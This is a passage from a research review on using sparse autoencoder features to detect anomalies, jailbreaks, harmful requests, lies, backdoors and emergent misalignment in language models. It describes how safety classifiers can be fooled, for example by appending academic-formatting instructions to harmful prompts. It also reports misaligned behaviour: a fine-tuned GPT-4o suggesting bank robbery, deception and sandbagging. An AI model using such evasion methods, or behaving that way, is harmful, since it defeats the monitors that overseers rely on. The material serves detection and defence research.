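Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the three signs in what they call an energy score:

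F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

In the first term, D is the decoder matrix, so Dz is the reconstruction, and s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data. In the second term, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is the share of training examples on which that feature was active.

A feature that was active on 0.1% of training tokens and now has a strength of 2 adds 2 × log(0.999/0.001), or about 13.8, to the score. A feature that was active half the time adds nothing at any strength, because log(0.5/0.5) is zero. One that was active 90% of the time lowers the score by about 4.4 at a strength of 2.

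If features are either on or off and fire independently, the second term equals the negative log probability of the whole pattern of features, up to a constant. Real features vary in strength and often fire together, so this is only an approximation. The score also doesn't account for unusual combinations of common features. For example, if French text and computer code are both common in the training data but never occur together, a text that mixes them doesn't get a higher score for the combination.

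### Typos, Shakespeare and poetry

It is hard to find text that is certainly unfamiliar to a large language model, so Suresh and colleagues first trained a small one with 25 million parameters. Its only training data was TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of typos. They then introduced typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changing capitalisation. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text was divided into tokens.

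Texts with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features in layer 6 than clean texts. The average energy score was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 for text with typos in half the words. The first term of the score's formula is 1 when the reconstruction error is at its median, so scores this high should come almost entirely from the second term. However, Suresh and colleagues describe the two terms as similar in scale.

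The table shows how well three scores separated clean texts from texts with typos, measured by AUROC. Entropy is a standard measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

At the 80% level, an energy score threshold two standard deviations above the clean average flagged 99.8% of the texts with typos and 2.3% of the clean ones. At 20%, the two groups' scores overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well.

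At 20%, the energy score was also almost uncorrelated with the other two scores (below 0.09 in absolute value), which Suresh and colleagues take as evidence that it captures something different. But at 80%, its correlation was 0.43 with entropy and 0.66 with the Mahalanobis distance. The scores therefore disagree most when typos are few and all three are less accurate, so part of the disagreement may be noise.

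Shakespeare's works had an average energy score of 600.4, higher than stories with typos in half their words, and more recent poetry scored 558.0. These results make sense for a model trained only on simple stories, and they show that a high score doesn't necessarily mean an input is dangerous.

The energy score appears fairly robust to the choice of SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, but Suresh and colleagues got nearly identical results with SAEs trained from three other random starting points. The scores at different layers also mostly identified the same texts as unusual when 80% of words had typos.

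The effect was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data probably included many typos. Typos in 80% of words raised the average score on TinyStories from 771.8 to 858.9, but the two groups overlapped more than in the small model. On MMLU questions, typos in just 5% of words cut Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as typos became more frequent. Accuracy fell less, from 53.7% to 46.3% with typos in 75% of words, in a version of the test designed to exclude questions from the model's training data. More features can thus be active when answers are worse, but typos could cause both separately.

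### Successful jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues also looked for signs of unusual processing in jailbreaks. They gave 9,938 prompts from a public collection to Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model classified 46% of them as successful in getting an improper answer. They then selected the 100 features whose activity at the prompt's last token correlated most strongly with success. On average, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these features and failed ones activated 5.3.

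This detection is supervised, because the researchers needed to know which jailbreaks had worked to choose the features. Features chosen for their link with success should be more active in successful jailbreaks. Successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that choice. In a further test, a one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around normal examples alone, sorted the prompts by the number of additional active features. It correctly identified 67.4% of successful jailbreaks and 68.0% of failed ones, where guessing would get half of each right.

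Both groups consisted of attacks, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that the method could tell a jailbreak from an ordinary request.

The same paper also uses the features to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks. The researchers trained small LoRA adapters in the layers before layer 19 so that successful jailbreaks would produce feature strengths at layer 19 close to the average for failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09%, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

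The paper also reports two success rates for this repair. After training, the model refused 93% of all the test prompts, including many that the original model had also refused. Of the jailbreaks that had worked on the original model, 90.39% now failed. The remaining 9.61% make up only about 4% of all prompts. Since the trained model failed to refuse 7% of all prompts, the other 3% or so must be prompts that the original model had refused.

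It is less clear that the SAE was necessary. Suresh and colleagues did not compare the repair with ordinary training on refusals or with the same procedure applied to raw activations. They compared it only with a separate prompt classifier, which flagged 48.3% of the prompts. They also used the method to help Llama answer questions about speech transcripts containing many errors, which raised accuracy from 49.5% to 58.3%. Accuracy on the clean versions rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so much of the gain probably came from general practice at the task.

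### Normal output, abnormal reason

Sometimes neither the input nor the output looks strange, but the model arrives at the output in an unusual way. Detecting such cases is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief replaces it with a convincing fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. A detector should flag the second case, even if no one has seen the trick before. It should ignore a strange input that the model handles in the normal way.

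Researchers hope to catch a model that behaves well in training for one reason and later behaves differently for another. Hidden backdoor triggers are a convenient test case. ARC's proposal requires an explanation of the model's normal behaviour and a way to check whether it covers a new case, but ARC acknowledges that there is no adequate definition of such an explanation yet. In most experiments, researchers have instead looked for unusual activations, assuming that an abnormal reason will show up in them.

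The non-profit research group EleutherAI tested this with what it calls quirky models. It fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of texts and other subjects. EleutherAI trained detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, as examples of normal inputs. It then tested whether they could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with names that weren't in the detectors' training data.

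In EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, which didn't use SAEs, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral 7B. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* moved to Llama 3.1 8B and added two scores based on SAE features. One was a version of the Mahalanobis distance that treats features as independent. The other counted the active features that had never been active on the trusted examples, a simple form of the rare-feature signal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, give the averages for Llama:

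| What the detector reads | Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Local outlier factor (compares a point with its neighbours) | 0.762 |
| Raw activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 |
| SAE features | Number of never-before-seen features | 0.737 |
| SAE features | Mahalanobis distance, features treated as independent | 0.729 |

The SAE scores were no better than the simpler ones, and they succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the results of counting new features correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Both SAE scores were almost perfect on addition and multiplication. But on sentiment questions, where Llama had also learned the Bob-like behaviour, the average for all detectors was 0.53, close to guessing.

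These SAEs were trained on the base model, before fine-tuning introduced the unusual behaviour, so they may have lacked features for it. They were also TopK SAEs, so an unusual input could not change the total number of active features. An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model might do better, but the detectors that used raw activations had neither limitation and still performed poorly on the same tasks.

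The team also tried methods that estimate how much each attention head influenced an answer, which come closer to examining the reasons for it. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these consistently beat methods that look only at activations. After the Llama results, the team gave this line of work a lower priority.

### What image classifiers suggest

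SAE-based detection has had clearer success with images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several layers of each of several classifiers that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They then calculated the average feature strengths for each category. They score a new image by comparing its feature strengths with the averages for the category that the classifier chose. A low similarity suggests that the image belongs to none of the categories.

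On a vision transformer, the method had an average AUROC of 0.924 on images of unfamiliar things, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, its lead was negligible (0.896 to 0.893). The transformer gains were largest on images very unlike ImageNet photographs, such as handwritten digits. On SSB-Hard, a set of images closer to the ImageNet categories, the method scored 0.726 and tied with the best of the other methods. Some of its advantage came from using several layers, which also helped a nearest-neighbour method on raw activations.

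Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, explain why comparing features by category might work. When a classifier wrongly calls an unfamiliar image a plant pot, the image does activate the features typical of plant pots, but more weakly and more evenly than a real plant pot would. Their score therefore compares the relative strengths of a category's main features:

D = Σ P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

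P_i is feature i's share of the total activity in the new image, and Q_i is its usual share for the category. If two features normally split the activity 80% to 20%, an image with the same split gets a score of zero, and one with an even split gets about 0.22.

Oh and colleagues use TopK SAEs because an L1 penalty can leave many weak activations that obscure this pattern. Suresh and colleagues avoid TopK because it fixes the number of active features, which their method needs to vary. The best SAE for anomaly detection therefore depends on which warning sign the method measures.

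Two ideas from this work could carry over to text: comparing an input with similar normal inputs instead of with an overall average, and reading several layers. The results may not carry over, because they come from image classifiers, which have a fixed list of categories and a well-defined training set. A language model has no such categories, and its training data includes so much of the internet that it is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar.

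### Comparing texts with similar texts

Chen and colleagues get around the lack of categories by letting an algorithm group the normal texts. They tested this on six chat models, from Qwen2 1.5B to Gemma 4 26B, with a pool of about 206,000 safe examples per model. Their simpler method works as follows:

1. Record the activation at the last token of the model's own answer to each safe prompt, and convert it into SAE features.
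2. Sort these examples into clusters with similar feature strengths.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often across all the safe examples.
4. For a new answer, find the nearest cluster and add up how far the strengths of these features differ from the cluster's average.

This method leaves out rare features, which have the most weight in the energy score. Including every feature reduced the AUROC from 0.900 to 0.781 on gpt-oss-20b and from 0.856 to 0.766 on Gemma, though it made little difference on the other four models. A second method adapts the SAE to each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

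The unsafe examples were requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. The table shows results averaged over the five larger models, and its last column shows how many unsafe examples each method catches when it wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. A Gaussian mixture describes the raw activations as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters.

| Method | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught |
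|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction error, adapted to each cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| Distance between common SAE features | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture on raw activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance on raw activations | 0.893 | 48% |
| Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

Reconstruction error can therefore be a useful alarm, but it was barely better than a Gaussian mixture, which needs no SAE. Neither would be practical as the only safeguard if unsafe cases were rare. If one case in 1,000 were unsafe, the best method in the table that used no unsafe examples would raise about 80 false alarms for each unsafe case it caught.

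These scores also reflect the model's answer as well as the prompt, so the method can't flag an input before the model has responded. Some of the signal may come from refusals, since the end of a refusal probably looks different from the end of a helpful answer.

The evidence that SAE features improve anomaly detection in language models is therefore weak. The energy score's clearest advantage over the Mahalanobis distance was in a very small model, on typos that a spellchecker would also have caught. EleutherAI found no advantage on quirky models, and Chen and colleagues found only a small one on unsafe text.

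When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two collections that the detector hadn't seen, the AUROC of the simpler method fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, which means the method tended to rate harmless examples as more suspicious than unsafe ones.

The researchers fixed this by adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. This raised the AUROC of both SAE methods to between 0.96 and 0.99, about as good as the linear probe. But the adjustment requires labelled unsafe examples, which anomaly detection was supposed to make unnecessary. The harmless examples also came from the same two collections as the test, so harmless inputs from a third unfamiliar collection could set off false alarms again.

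## Do features detect harmful or sensitive text better than linear probes?

A researcher with labelled examples of harmful and harmless text can train a linear probe instead of looking for anomalies. However, the probe can use any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to harm. If every harmful example ended with a full stop and no harmless one did, a probe could get a perfect score by detecting full stops, but it would then miss harmful requests without one.

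Researchers hoped that SAE features would reduce this problem. A sparse probe is a linear probe that uses only k features, usually those whose average strengths differ most between the two groups:

score = c + Σ w_i z_i, with one weight w_i for each of those k features

If each feature stands for a concept, and harmfulness is a simple combination of a few concepts, a probe trained on the features should find those concepts and be unlikely to learn accidental patterns. It might do slightly worse on text like its training examples, because an SAE loses some information, but it should do better on text unlike them, which is called out of distribution (OOD).

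### Google DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this hypothesis in March 2025. They tried to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A harmful request still counted as harmful when a jailbreak got the model to comply.

To make the task harder, they hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and turned some into harmless requests that still looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution test used different sources, jailbreaks and harmless rewrites.

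| | Training | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests), Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | three role-play prompts and a computer-generated suffix | two other jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless rewrites | count the words, ignore one instruction | repeat in capitals, list synonyms |

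The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the OOD test. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate the training examples properly. Sets of about 20 features could, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the OOD test. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

Google DeepMind had trained the SAEs without any of the model's own chat responses, and the researchers suspected that this explained part of the gap to the linear probe. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of that gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about equally well.

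In another experiment, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. This probe could use every feature, so sparsity didn't limit it. Its AUROC was only about 0.002 lower than that of the probe on x for familiar kinds of text, but on the OOD test it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned one. A drop of 0.048, from 0.999 to 0.951, means that the probe ranks about one pair in 20 the wrong way round, instead of one in 1,000. Some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent in an unfamiliar form was therefore in the reconstruction error.

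Smith and colleagues weren't sure why the sparse probes transferred poorly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed the relevant concepts or captured them imprecisely. An SAE can also have features for patterns that only happen to correlate with harm in the probe's training data. If it has a feature for question marks, a sparse probe can use that as easily as a feature for violence.

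### More than a hundred other tasks

Detecting harmful intent might simply be a bad task for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse probes on Gemma 2 9B with 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The main tests were repeated on Llama 3.1 8B.

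Different classifiers suit different tasks, so they measured what SAE probes add to a researcher's existing toolkit:

1. Train five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.
2. For each dataset, choose the classifier with the best AUROC on validation data and record its AUROC on separate test data.
3. Add SAE probes that use 16 or 128 features, and repeat the choice.
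4. Compare the two test results.

Choosing between methods on validation data guards against wins that are due to chance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels say they were at first excited by wins on very noisy datasets, but these disappeared when they had to pick the better method without seeing the test results.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit there, so they also tried four harder conditions:

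| Condition | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | between 2 and 1,024 training examples |
| Class imbalance | between 5% and 95% of examples in the positive class |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Covariate shift | test texts altered, for example by translation (8 datasets) |

Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance when data was scarce or imbalanced, although the procedure sometimes chose them for as many as 40 datasets. In the other two conditions, validation performance would have predicted test performance poorly, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations. The SAE probe did worse on average in both conditions.

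A meaningful feature can still generalise badly. A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts, but only 0.64 after translation into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The feature's connection to the task wasn't accidental, but its label was broader than what it detected, and English examples alone couldn't have revealed that.

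### Reading the whole prompt

An earlier study from Anthropic was more favourable to features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests about biological weapons. They used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and included extra biology text in the dictionaries' training data.

Many probes use only the activation at the prompt's last token. Bricken and colleagues instead recorded each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, a method called max-pooling, so a feature that fires only once near the beginning still counts. With max-pooling, features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on machine-written prompts. The difference was larger when the researchers translated the prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in base64, a way of writing data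 as letters and digits. On these altered prompts, features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. But raw activations at the last token did better on human data, and the team asked readers to treat all of these results as preliminary.

Kantamneni and colleagues think the baseline was too weak. Bricken and colleagues had also max-pooled the raw activations, taking the highest value of each coordinate separately, which isn't very informative when single coordinates have no clear meaning. An attention probe is a better way to read a whole prompt:

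score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_s exp(q · x_s)

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The learned vector v detects the property, and the learned vector q determines the weight a_t of each token.

SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. In tests on 60 datasets, max-pooling features across the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines included attention probes. Much of the features' apparent advantage therefore came from reading the whole prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against explaining every disagreement between studies this way, because the studies also differ in their models, classifiers and methods of selecting features.

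### Personal data at Rakuten

The best practical result for SAE probes comes from the technology company Rakuten, which wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of English and Japanese messages to its AI agent. To protect users' privacy, the classifiers had to learn from synthetic messages and then work on real ones.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system in which Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the main model and processes each message. An SAE converts its layer-12 activations into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses them to label each token as personal data or not. On real messages, these SAE probes found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations did, including attention probes that Goodfire had tuned extensively. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

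A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, was as good as the probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and better when finding half of an item was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are still more flexible, because a company that already runs the extra model can add another probe at almost no cost. It also reports that asking a language model to classify the messages cost 10 to 500 times as much as using probes for comparable accuracy. Both advantages apply equally to probes on raw activations.

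Goodfire was surprised that its features beat the raw activations. To explain the result, it suggests that the change from synthetic to real data was larger than the shifts in earlier studies, and that its relatively small dictionary may have split concepts less finely. The task also required classifying each token, whereas Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues classified whole prompts.

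Language may be another reason. On synthetic data, SAE probes beat probes on raw activations in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English alone. Bricken and colleagues also found the largest advantage for SAE probes on text that included translations. The living-room feature is a counterexample, so the benefit must depend on which features a probe uses.

*Qwen-Scope* tests how well features selected in English detect toxic text in other languages. Its detector flags a text if any of a few selected features fires anywhere in it. The researchers select features that fire on a much larger share of toxic texts than of clean ones, without training a classifier. In English, the detector's F1 score was above 0.90, and it kept about 99% of its performance with a tenth of the labelled examples. The English features also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic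 and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic. These scores don't show whether a linear probe trained on the same examples would have transferred better.

### Newer models and dictionaries

Later tests have mostly been unfavourable to SAE probes, with one clear exception. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to train detectors for jailbreaks, harmful requests and instructions hidden in documents. To imitate a new kind of input, Fomin trained the detectors on all but one dataset at a time and tested them on the one left out.

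Even the linear probe on raw activations did much worse when the test prompts came from different datasets than the training prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. The probe on SAE features scored 0.838 in the harder test. The next table gives the share of prompts each method classified correctly in that test.

| Model | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
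| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

The Gemma result used a dictionary from Gemma Scope 2, so newer SAEs may be better for this purpose. But the raw probe's low accuracy on Gemma is odd, because its AUROC was 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the threshold for calling a prompt malicious, and the raw probe's threshold may not have suited the new datasets. If so, a better threshold could remove some or all of the SAE's lead.

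Fomin also tested directly whether using features avoids accidental patterns. A classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time from SAE features at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 86.4% from raw activations at the same layer. He then checked how much each feature's weight changed when he left out a dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma lost at least half their weight or changed sign, which suggests that they were useful mainly for recognising a particular dataset. These shares vary widely with the cutoff.

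*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that SAE features and raw activations detected lies about equally well in Gemma 2 27B. Neither is a dependable lie detector. In the paper's tests on another model, Mistral Small 3.1, logistic regression on raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.47 across four kinds of lie that were not in its training data, which is no better than guessing.

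Better SAE designs haven't improved probing much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beats older ones on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but is only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

A good probing score is also weak evidence that a dictionary contains meaningful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some weights kept at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on SAEBench's sparse probing test, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

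The problem may lie partly in how an SAE computes its features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies new combinations of known concepts, which is one way to describe an unfamiliar jailbreak. In its toy example, the training data contains concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. When there are more concepts than dimensions, linear probes and SAEs both fail on the missing pair, even when the SAEs are trained on the true concepts. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of directions separately for each input, recovers all three concepts. It is slower than an SAE's single encoding step, and we can't tell from a toy example how much it would help on real text.

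Linear probes also have difficulty with new inputs, so the near-perfect result from Google DeepMind's first test isn't typical. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes usefully complement text-only classifiers for detecting cyberattack requests, but that changes in the type of input remain a problem for both.

### Finding faults in a dataset

SAEs also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their dataset. In an early version of their experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that the harmless set included questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. A probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the final tests, so the SAE probably improved the linear probe's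 out-of-distribution result too.

Bricken and colleagues found a similar fault and showed that an attacker could exploit it. One feature that pushed the classifier strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. In the training data, such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts. The researchers wrote three such endings and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. Endings such as polite thanks, which the researchers found by examining the raw classifier's largest weights, were far less effective.

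Linear probes can find some of the same dataset faults as sparse autoencoder features. In a dataset Kantamneni and colleagues used for telling AI-written text from human writing, the best feature fired mainly on punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. When they ran a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have revealed the problem. In a well-known grammar dataset, both a single feature and a linear probe flagged ungrammatical sentences that were labelled "grammatical". A vote among three language models put the share of wrong labels at about 25%.

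Kantamneni and Engels still found the work much easier with SAEs, because websites such as Neuronpedia already provide labels and example texts for each feature. A probe also combines everything it has learned into one score, so its top examples may reveal only the most important accidental pattern. With features, a researcher can look at the second and third most important patterns separately. The SAE can come from a different model than the one being monitored, because the fault is in the data.

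### Google DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues announced in the same post that their team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They called the probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify the change. They also cited known flaws in SAE features, how rarely SAEs had beaten good baselines on a realistic task, and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning.

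Despite this decision, the team expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and it admitted that it couldn't tell which of their flaws were fixable. It also encouraged work on what limits SAEs in practice, and it released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

In the comments, Marks objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. He saw no strong reason to expect that they would. Even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe, and a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gives one reason. If a task depends on 100 of the model's concepts, a linear probe can use them all, but a probe limited to 16 features will miss most of them, however good the features are.

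Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. He argued that if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs as practical tools, whether the SAE's dictionary is bad or the model has no concept of harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly lower score from SAEs, but thought the gap was too large.

Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probes, whose poor results could come from the limit on the number of features. It doesn't explain the result with reconstructions, because that probe could use every feature and still lost accuracy on new inputs. At least part of the failure was therefore specific to the SAEs. For someone who only needs a detector, the explanation matters little, since the linear probe needs less compute and worked better on this task.

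Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier keeps. He had already tried this in SHIFT, which removes features a person judges irrelevant to the task. Later evidence is mixed. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance, dropping the low-ranked ones raised out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, much less than the accuracy lost when the inputs changed. Fomin's Gemma classifier gained only 0.7 percentage points in accuracy when he removed 22 features that depended on particular datasets, though he had identified them from their weights rather than their meaning.

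Choosing directions by their meaning can make a probe more robust, but this has worked better with directions that don't come from an SAE. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on other kinds of deception. They had a language model describe each of the top 100 principal components of the activations from example texts, then kept the 19 it considered most likely to apply to deception in general. This raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, without using any examples from that test. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

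## Can features uncover backdoors and hidden goals?

Someone auditing a model for hidden problems often doesn't know what to look for. The model might have a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the prompt. It might also have learned a goal in training that it hides when asked about it. In either case, the auditor has no labelled examples of the bad behaviour to train a probe on.

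An SAE doesn't need such examples, so the auditor can check which of its features are unexpectedly active. Mechanistic anomaly detection has a similar aim, but it looks for individual unusual inputs, while an audit looks for something wrong with the model as a whole.

### Comparing two versions of a model

To know which features are unexpectedly active, an auditor needs something to compare them with. The usual choice is an earlier version of the same model, and researchers call this comparison model diffing. They give both versions the same prompts, encode the activations with the same SAE, and compute for each feature i

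Δ_i = (average strength of i in the changed model) − (average strength of i in the original)

The features with the largest differences are the first to inspect. For example, if fine-tuning a model on medical advice sharply raised a feature for sarcasm, that would be a good reason to recheck the training data. The method depends on fine-tuning leaving the model's feature directions mostly in place, because otherwise the old dictionary would no longer fit the model.

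### The toxic persona

The best-known use of model diffing concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. The first known case came from training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice on eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. When they asked a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

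They looked for the cause as follows:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text.
2. Give 44 test questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features whose average strength rose most.
3. Steer the original model with each of these features, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
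4. Steer the misaligned models away from each of the ten, and check that they improve.
5. Read the texts that activate these features most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect was only tenth in the ranking from step 2, and another of the final ten was 573rd. The ranking therefore greatly narrowed the search, but finding the features that mattered still required steering.

Wang and colleagues named the strongest feature "toxic persona". It fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and they had different effects. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while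 a feature for sarcasm and satire made it state falsehoods.

These results suggest an explanation for emergent misalignment. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. If fine-tuning rewards bad car advice, strengthening a character who would give it is an easy way to earn the reward, but that character also behaves badly on other topics.

The finding also holds outside OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared features in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with single features raised the misalignment rate to as much as 62% in normal models and brought it nearly back to its original level in misaligned ones. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

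### How early is the warning?

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The feature therefore responds to a smaller share of bad data than the test does. Each mixture produced a separate model, so this doesn't show that the feature would give an earlier warning within one training run. It is also unclear whether the alarm at 5% was correct. The feature may have picked up a real change that the 44 questions missed, or it may have responded to a change too small to affect behaviour. Evidence from a model trained to cheat on coding problems favours the first possibility. The feature was also more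 active in that model, which scored 0% on the same test, although other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

OpenAI's researchers knew what had gone wrong before they began. They chose the features using questions that brought out the behaviour and a grader that detected it. In a harder version, they ranked features only by how much their activity changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 of 2.1 million, few enough for a person to read through. But without a test for the behaviour, the researchers couldn't have used steering to tell which of the 100 were responsible.

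They write that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods did, though they give no measured comparison. The most practical remedy, which didn't need an SAE, was to fine-tune the misaligned model on a few hundred good examples. This almost eliminated the misalignment, even when the examples came from another subject.

### Do different backdoors share features?

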